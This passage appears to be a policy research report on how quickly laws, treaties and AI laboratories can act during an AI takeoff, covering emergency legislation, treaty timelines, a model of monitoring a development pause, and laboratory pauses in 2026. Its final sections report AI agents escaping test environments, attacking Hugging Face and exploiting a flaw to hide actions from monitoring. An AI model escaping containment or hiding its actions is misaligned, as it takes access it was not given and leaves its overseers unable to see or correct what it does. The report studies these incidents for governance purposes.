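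New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that these laws mostly require companies to produce documents like those they already published voluntarily. This helps explain the speed, since companies can comply without building much new.

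Checking what companies write takes longer to set up than requiring them to write it. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers. That would add a step, because the state would have to approve the certifiers before they could inspect anything.

Congress had passed no comparable law when Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026. They describe frontier AI development in the United States as almost entirely unregulated, and mention that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They thought a Senate proposal for federal testing of advanced models had no serious chance of passing. Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The White House Accord of September 2026 is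 a voluntary agreement with companies. The British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, but had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

Averages that include only laws that passed make legislatures look faster than they are, because they leave out attempts that are still unfinished. In London, a wait for legislation that began in July 2024 was still going on more than two years later.

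### Laws passed in days

Governments can pass laws much faster in an emergency. The table gives the dates of both the first clear sign of trouble and the bill, because how long a law seems to have taken can depend heavily on which date you count from.

| Law | First clear sign | Bill introduced | Bill becomes law | Days from sign to law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | 14 February 1933: Michigan closes its banks | 9 March | 9 March | 23 |
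| USA PATRIOT Act | 11 September 2001: terrorist attacks | 23 October | 26 October | 45 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | 31 January 2020: first confirmed British cases | 19 March | 25 March | 54 |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act (UK) | 27 March 2025: British Steel consults on closing its furnaces | 12 April | 12 April | 16 |

The date of the first sign is debatable, especially for the bank crisis, which had been building for years. An earlier date would only make the times in the last column longer. In each case, the few days in Parliament or Congress came after weeks in which people noticed the problem, argued about it and drafted the bill.

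All four crises were obvious, so legislators did not have to agree on a theory of what might happen in a few years. By March 1933, savers could not withdraw their money. In April 2025, the British government feared that the Scunthorpe blast furnaces would run out of raw materials and might never restart.

Drafts also existed early. Treasury officials from the outgoing and incoming administrations worked on the banking bill before Congress met. The Justice Department had proposals ready about a week after the attacks of 2001, including some powers investigators had wanted for years. British officials could draw on a bill they had prepared for an influenza pandemic. They could hardly have produced more than 300 pages by mid-March without it. The steel act was short and dealt with one industry.

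The bills also met little opposition. The Senate passed the banking act by 73 votes to 7 and the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1. Neither British bill met enough resistance to force a vote on its passage through the Commons. A large party opposed to any of these bills could probably have delayed it by weeks.

Passing laws this quickly left little time for scrutiny. In 1933 members of the House had no printed copies of the Emergency Banking Act. They heard it read aloud and passed it after about forty minutes of debate. The House voted on the PATRIOT Act the day after the final bill appeared, under a procedure that allowed no amendments. Mistakes with such laws can show up quickly. In May 2020, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges police had brought under the Coronavirus Act and found all of them wrong, because police had used a power meant for potentially infectious people against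 people who did not fit that description.

Legislators can limit the damage with an expiry date. Most of the Coronavirus Act was due to lapse after two years, and several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act were due to lapse after four. But Congress made most of those surveillance powers permanent in 2006, and the steel act has no expiry date.

A law on AI could pass this quickly if the danger became equally obvious while there was still time to act. The accidents of July 2026 became public within weeks, but they did not produce the near-unanimity of 1933 or 2001. It might be even harder to agree about a takeoff hidden inside a laboratory.

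### New institutions in a moderate takeoff

Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff would be too short for people to develop new systems. But it can last for years, and governments have set up important institutions in less time.

The US Department of Homeland Security is the largest example. President George W. Bush created a small White House office for homeland security less than a month after the September 2001 attacks. He proposed a full department in June 2002 and signed the law creating it on 25 November. The department opened on 24 January 2003, sixteen months after the attacks, and most of its 22 planned agencies moved in on 1 March.

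Britain created the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) faster by doing so without legislation. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the institute in November, a little over six months later. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities. Bullock (2026) credits it with early successes and says it gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But because it has no basis in statute, it depends on companies to give it access to their models.

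Both cases count against Bostrom's claim as he worded it. In the claim's defence, neither institution was wholly new. Homeland Security took over existing agencies with their staff and legal powers, and the British institute grew out of a taskforce. Opening an institution is also much easier than making it work well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, put the creation of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and still had the department's management on the list a decade later.

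Winter and Bullock's view is closer to Bostrom's. They argue that the capacity to govern very advanced AI "will take years" to build, a phrase that also appears in the summary on the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* page. Their main reason is the difficulty of hiring AI experts, because private companies can pay them many times a government salary and official hiring is slow. A new office must also learn to handle companies' secrets safely. On this evidence, a takeoff of three months would be too short to found an agency. Two years would be long enough to found one, and perhaps to make it useful if the work was narrow and experts were willing to join.

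### Powers prepared in advance

In two of the four emergencies, governments relied largely on existing laws. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, three days before Congress met, under a 1917 wartime law on trade with the enemy. His authority to use it in peacetime was doubtful, so Congress approved the closure afterwards in the Emergency Banking Act. In England, the government confined people to their homes from 26 March 2020 under a 1984 public health act, to which Parliament had added the relevant powers in 2008, after the SARS epidemic.

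The EU took more than five years to get its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and its first use of them took about three weeks. If a government already has such powers when a takeoff of a few months begins, only the time needed to use them matters.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have turned this idea into a programme they call "radical optionality". They start from four premises: AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it; a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and building the capacity for oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being able to make good ones later. Most of that spending would be wasted if AI progress stalled, but they think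 the stakes justify it even if the chance of success is small.

Their proposals include:

- reports from developers to the government, with audits to check them
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even where nobody has broken a law
- government testing of models, and better security against theft
- a reserve of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency
- rules that come into effect only if a stated event occurs

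They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models the rules cover. California's SB 1047, for example, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed another bill to change the limit, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation much sooner.

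Critics worry about what governments would do with the powers. Bullock puts the objection in terms of a hammer: agencies that have one may start to see nails. He and Winter reply that their proposals "aren't weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse", and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports the programme but doubts this reply. A determined government, he writes, can make an authority far more forceful than its drafters had imagined. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such powers would affect.)

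The historical record partly supports him. The 1933 act extended the 1917 statute to any national emergency that a president declared. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used the statute to restrict American investment abroad, relying on an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War. Congress barred new peacetime uses in 1977.

The PATRIOT Act is a closer parallel because it gave the government power to collect information. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government later used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans who were under no suspicion. James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the act, objected that Congress had never intended this, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the programme. Requiring test results from a handful of AI companies is a far smaller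 intrusion, so the risk is smaller too. But limiting a power to collecting information is less reassuring than Winter and Bullock suggest.

They do take the danger of emergency powers seriously. They left out a large expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic as an example, because they think the government misused emergency powers over a contract disagreement. They also admit that a real emergency might require a government to quickly take the same steps, such as forcing a company to change a model. Their programme therefore does more to help governments understand a crisis than to help them stop one.

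A second difficulty is democratic consent. An agency can change a rule faster if it skips the usual public comment period, but the public then loses its say. Winter and Bullock accept this conflict and answer that an unprepared government may take far less democratic steps when it panics. Their answer seems right for takeoffs of months, when a government without prepared powers would probably improvise them. It is less convincing for takeoffs of decades, when legislatures could consider each measure properly.

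Standing powers can also be lost, though those set by statute are harder to undo, as well as slower to create. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required some companies, about five by Winter and Bullock's estimate, to report to the Commerce Department every few months. Officials abandoned the rule before it took effect, after Donald Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

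### The durations by takeoff class

Some laws have no clear trigger, so the times below start from different events. The emergency laws appear twice because they fit into a fast takeoff only if the weeks before the bill are left out.

| Takeoff class of the same length | Measure | Counted from | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Four emergency laws | Introduction of the bill | Less than a day to 6 days |
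| Between fast and moderate | Four emergency laws | First clear sign | 16 to 54 days |
| Between fast and moderate | First requests under the AI Act | Start of enforcement powers | 22 days |
| Moderate (months) | UK AI Safety Institute | Announcement of the taskforce | 6 months |
| Moderate (months) | AI Omnibus in force | Proposal | 8 months |
| Moderate (months) | EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Grok scandal | 11 months |
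| Moderate (months) | California's SB 53 in effect | Introduction of the bill | 12 months |
| Moderate (years) | Department of Homeland Security opens | Attacks of September 2001 | 16 months |
| Moderate (years) | New York's RAISE Act in effect | Introduction of the bill | 22 months |
| Moderate (years) | AI Act enforceable for general-purpose models | Proposal | 5 years 3 months |
| Moderate (years) | AI Act's high-risk duties | Proposal | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
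| Slow | None of these measures | | Decades |

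## How long treaties take to negotiate and verify

A national law cannot stop a laboratory in another country, so slowing a takeoff everywhere would probably require a treaty. Bostrom mentions treaties only under slow takeoff, but some past treaties took far less than decades. Governments had a new convention in force about six months after the Chernobyl accident, although the ban on chemical weapons took almost thirty years.

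The time a treaty takes can be divided into four stages. First, governments agree to talk and negotiators settle a text. Second, states ratify it (formally accept that it binds them, usually after a vote in parliament). Third, the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Fourth, somebody has to be able to check that the parties comply.

### Five treaties, stage by stage

| Treaty | Agreeing to talk | Negotiating | Entering into force | Starting verification | Total |
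| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | None | 6 months |
| New START | 2 months | 11 months | 10 months | 2 months | 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 20 months | 9 months | 16 months | States report on themselves | 3 years 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 11 months | 10 years 2 months |
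| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years | 13 years | 4 years 3 months | 1 month | 29 years |

(The stages are rounded, so they do not always add up to the total.)

The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across its borders. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Experts began drafting the convention in July, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident.

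New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The two presidents announced talks in April 2009 and signed the treaty a year later. Inspections could begin in April 2011.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The table's count starts in March 1985, when governments adopted a framework treaty on ozone and agreed to work towards a protocol. But two chemists had published a warning about these chemicals in 1974. If that was the first warning sign, the response took more than fourteen years.

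The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United Nations called for such an agreement in December 1961, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons then had to conclude separate inspection agreements with the IAEA. Finland's took effect first, in February 1972, and the one for West Germany, Italy and several of their neighbours took effect in 1977. Even then, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme and discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A verification system can therefore run for many years before it is good enough to catch a determined cheat.

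Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a chemical weapons treaty in 1968, set up a working group in 1980, and opened the treaty for signature in January 1993. Inspections started about a month after the treaty entered into force in 1997, because a preparatory commission had spent the ratification years hiring and training inspectors. The last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023.

Verification can begin before a treaty enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an extreme case. It opened for signature in 1996 and can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later, some of them still have not, but the treaty's monitoring stations are already working and detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

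### Why some take months and others decades

Washington and Moscow signed seven agreements to limit their offensive nuclear weapons, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010. This fuller set is a better sample than five well-known treaties. The median time from the start of talks to signature was 30 months. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was the quickest, at about six months, while START I took nine years. Two of the seven, SALT II and START II, never entered into force.

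The economists Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel found in 2016 that American trade deals took about a year and a half to negotiate on average, and more than three and a half years from the start of talks to implementation, so more than half of the time came after negotiations ended. The figures exclude talks that failed, and trade partners have less to fear from each other than nuclear rivals do.

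How long a treaty takes depends more on how many countries must ratify it than on how many negotiate it. START I took nine years with only two countries. The Early Notification Convention needed three states to ratify it and entered into force in a month. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals it controls, the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. Among these four, the treaties that needed more ratifications took longer to get them. Negotiators choose these thresholds, so they can bring a treaty into force sooner by accepting fewer members at first.

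Negotiators also save time by working from earlier texts. In 1985 the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents, which the experts worked from after Chernobyl. New START reused many definitions and inspection practices from START I.

A shock can speed up negotiations, especially when the rivals draw the same lesson from it. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and it was working ten weeks later. But a shock does not always help so much. After Iraq's chemical attack on Halabja killed thousands of people in March 1988, negotiators in Geneva still needed more than four years to finish the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

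Agreeing on verification seems to take the most time. Talks on banning nuclear tests had been stuck since 1958, partly over inspections to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left out underground tests and finished a treaty banning all others in ten days. It was in force by October. The Moscow Treaty, which was also negotiated quickly, had no inspection rules of its own. START I had hundreds of pages of them, although disputes about missile defence and the state of US-Soviet relations also delayed it.

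Changing an existing treaty can be much faster. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which did not need a vote in the US Senate. The United States and Russia completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two weeks after Joe Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have expired. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without further ratification. Both clauses are standing powers in the sense used above.

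### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI treaty already exists, but it has moved slowly. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes two years of work by the members, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States. The convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it was not designed to restrain a takeoff.

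The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. Two years after it opened for signature in September 2024, it was still not in force. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), only the EU had deposited its ratification by then, although the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had also signed. The European Parliament backed ratification only in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports.

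The low threshold has therefore not been enough. One reason, according to Portfolio, is that signing already earns a government credit for supporting the treaty, whereas ratifying may require a parliamentary vote, legal reviews and new domestic rules. Another is that once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will begin interpreting it and monitoring what they do. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Signatories already have one duty, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

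### The American and Chinese dialogue

A treaty to slow a takeoff would need the United States and China, whose governments have so far agreed only to talk. China Daily reported on 21 September 2026, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations that month. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

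Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. China's foreign ministry said the next round would be held the same month, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The incident channel had no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the governments had not decided which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

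On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also met separately for the promised exchange. Neither AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) nor WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions such a meeting. By contrast, the two countries' new Board of Trade, set up to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first session by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,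 tech disputes linger*.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

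Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but, as WGCU points out, did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. Xi spoke more generally of closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Eight weeks after the Washington summit, the two countries had a shared position but no text to ratify. That is not especially slow. New START took about seven weeks to go from the announcement of talks to the first round, though its negotiators already knew what they had to write.

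British prime minister Andy Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common AI standards in a "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. He would need support from both the United States and China, and few people know what form the pact would take.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

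Besides time to reach an agreement, the parties need time to react if one of them cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models how the time to react changes during a pause in AI development. The numbers are illustrative. Gan chose many of them and took several others from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed.

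The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to pause work on AI capabilities for 36 months but continue safety research. Gan focuses mainly on the danger that the follower secretly resumes capabilities work while the leader keeps its promise.

The follower makes progress in two ways: through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If its own research runs at a constant speed $a$, the initial capability gap is $G_0$, and diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches a stationary leader after

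$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in Gan's main example, where diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first.

A pause stops research on more capable AI, but the countries continue to install chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Returns to extra computing power diminish, so the speed at which a country could do research doubles only every year. The capability gap has not changed, but a follower that starts cheating later does its own research faster and needs less time to catch up. Gan calls this shrinking time the response window. (Here it runs from the start of the cheating, not from the first warning sign of a takeoff.)

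| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

If inspectors need ten months to discover cheating, they can catch it in time when it begins at the start of the pause. If it begins a year later, they discover it more than a month after the follower has caught up.

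The last two columns come from a game in which each government decides whether to comply. In units of value to a country, Gan sets mutual compliance at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is $q$, cheating is worth

$$3.2 - 2.2q$$

on average, which is no better than complying once $q$ reaches about 32%. Deterrence therefore needs much less than certain detection, although more than two-thirds of attempts would still succeed if somebody made them.

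The chance of being caught depends on how closely inspectors watch and for how long. If monitoring produces $m$ findings per month on average when there is cheating, and the window is $w$ months long, then

$$q = 1-e^{-mw}$$

For $q$ to reach 32%, $mw$ must be at least 0.383. A window half as long thus needs twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times $m$, and complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings per month. With that much monitoring, the window has to be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, deterrence would still be possible, but the monitoring it required would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement is worth to it.

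If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader needs one month to restart its own programme, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

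### The assumptions behind the dates

The result that the window shrinks depends mainly on computing power continuing to grow. In the model, an agreement that also froze the follower's computing power would keep the catch-up time constant, though inspectors would have to verify that freeze too. The exact dates are much less certain, because the values that the countries place on survival and strategic control help determine the critical window, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values.

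How similar the two rivals are matters a great deal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the main monitoring cost no agreement is possible even at the start. The leader might also cheat, and Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

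In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. Yet in Gan's main example, even if the follower cheated from the first day, the leader could wait out all 36 months and still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Cheating succeeds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can exploit it before the leader recovers.

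Other simplifications in the model make monitoring look easier than it may be. Monitoring never raises false alarms, and the cost of inspection leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. But countries could make the agreement more valuable by also committing to the same safety research and verifying it. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

Nuclear inspectors already work to similar deadlines. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of less readily usable material within a year. These deadlines are based roughly on how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon, and they have stayed much the same for decades. According to Gan, AI inspectors would have to shorten their deadlines during a single pause.

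### Which takeoffs leave time for a treaty

A moderate takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, would leave enough time for some treaties. New START took two years to go from the announcement of talks to inspections, which is well within the moderate range. The Montreal Protocol would also fit if governments had already begun to cooperate when the takeoff started. A treaty that many countries had to design from scratch, with inspections as thorough as those for chemical weapons, would fit only in a slow takeoff.

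A verified AI treaty between the United States and China would probably fall between these cases. It would have only two essential parties, but no predecessor like START I. Inspectors would need to count chips, audit data centres and check what companies train there, and no treaty has yet made this routine. Two years therefore looks optimistic unless experts test the methods before governments need them, as they did with the nuclear test ban's monitoring stations, which operate even though the treaty is not in force.

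In a takeoff of several months, governments might agree on a hotline, a duty to report accidents or a simple ban without inspections. Bostrom's remark that a moderate takeoff leaves little time for complicated coordination problems is right for a takeoff this short. A takeoff of days leaves time only for steps that an existing treaty provides for.

A pause would also change the length of the takeoff, which makes it harder to match treaties to takeoff classes. In Gan's main example, the modelled takeoff takes the leader 18 months without a pause. If the leader waits out a 36-month pause, it finishes at month 39.6. The total time more than doubles, but because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the remaining work takes only 3.6 months.

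## How quickly AI laboratories coordinate

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each can stop its own computers without asking a parliament or a foreign government. That should let them respond to a takeoff much faster than states can agree on a treaty. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its best models on the day one of them got out of its test environment. Yet by early December no group of laboratories had publicly accepted a limit on their work that outsiders could check.

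People use "coordination" for both of these and for much in between, so it helps to separate three things:

- **Unilateral pause:** one laboratory stops some of its own work.
- **Matching promises:** several laboratories publicly commit to the same thing and trust each other to do it.
- **Checked restraint:** several laboratories accept the same limit, and outsiders can verify that they keep to it.

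### Unilateral pauses

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them with tools. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Staff repaired the flaws, and on 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which implies that the pause began on the day of the incident.

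OpenAI's summer pause was longer and more piecemeal. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI traced the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

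The attack was not the only trigger. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and that it would slow Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the slowdown. Executives had decided years earlier what to do if a model became this capable, so in August they only had to decide whether Astra was such a model.

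The laboratories took longer to notice the incidents than to stop the work involved. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the July attack to discover that its own agents were responsible, and by then the victim had gone public. Anthropic was slower, as the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July went back to April. The company halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). But in mid-August it said that its most capable models needed no pause if staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a public split between the two leading laboratories. They had drawn different conclusions from similar accidents within weeks of each other.

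All these pauses were for repairs, and each company decided for itself when it had repaired enough. Outsiders could not easily follow the process. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

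### Matching promises

On 28 July, 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, employees of rival laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Clark, in *Import AI 467*, counts about 1,337 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing development, but the statement did not commit any company to act.

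The first commitments came 46 days later. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment that day.

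This is about as fast as coordination can get, but the two men had matched only the easiest of the three steps. Neither promised to train more slowly if the other did. Altman had already written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 17 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord included more companies than the September pledges had, but committed them to less. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and cannot be enforced in court. Accounts of its central promise differ. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)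 says that companies "pledged" to work with independent auditors or evaluators, while CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that Trump "encouraged" them to.

Laboratories have also copied each other's promises without a joint event. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed three months later with the framework that eventually slowed Astra, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic.

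### Turning the pledges into access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted every company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

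The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate, mostly over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

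Anthropic began giving METR access on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Only METR has these terms, and evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

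OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)), and Transluce's pilot will last six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

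The assessors have less access than Altman's phrase suggested. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

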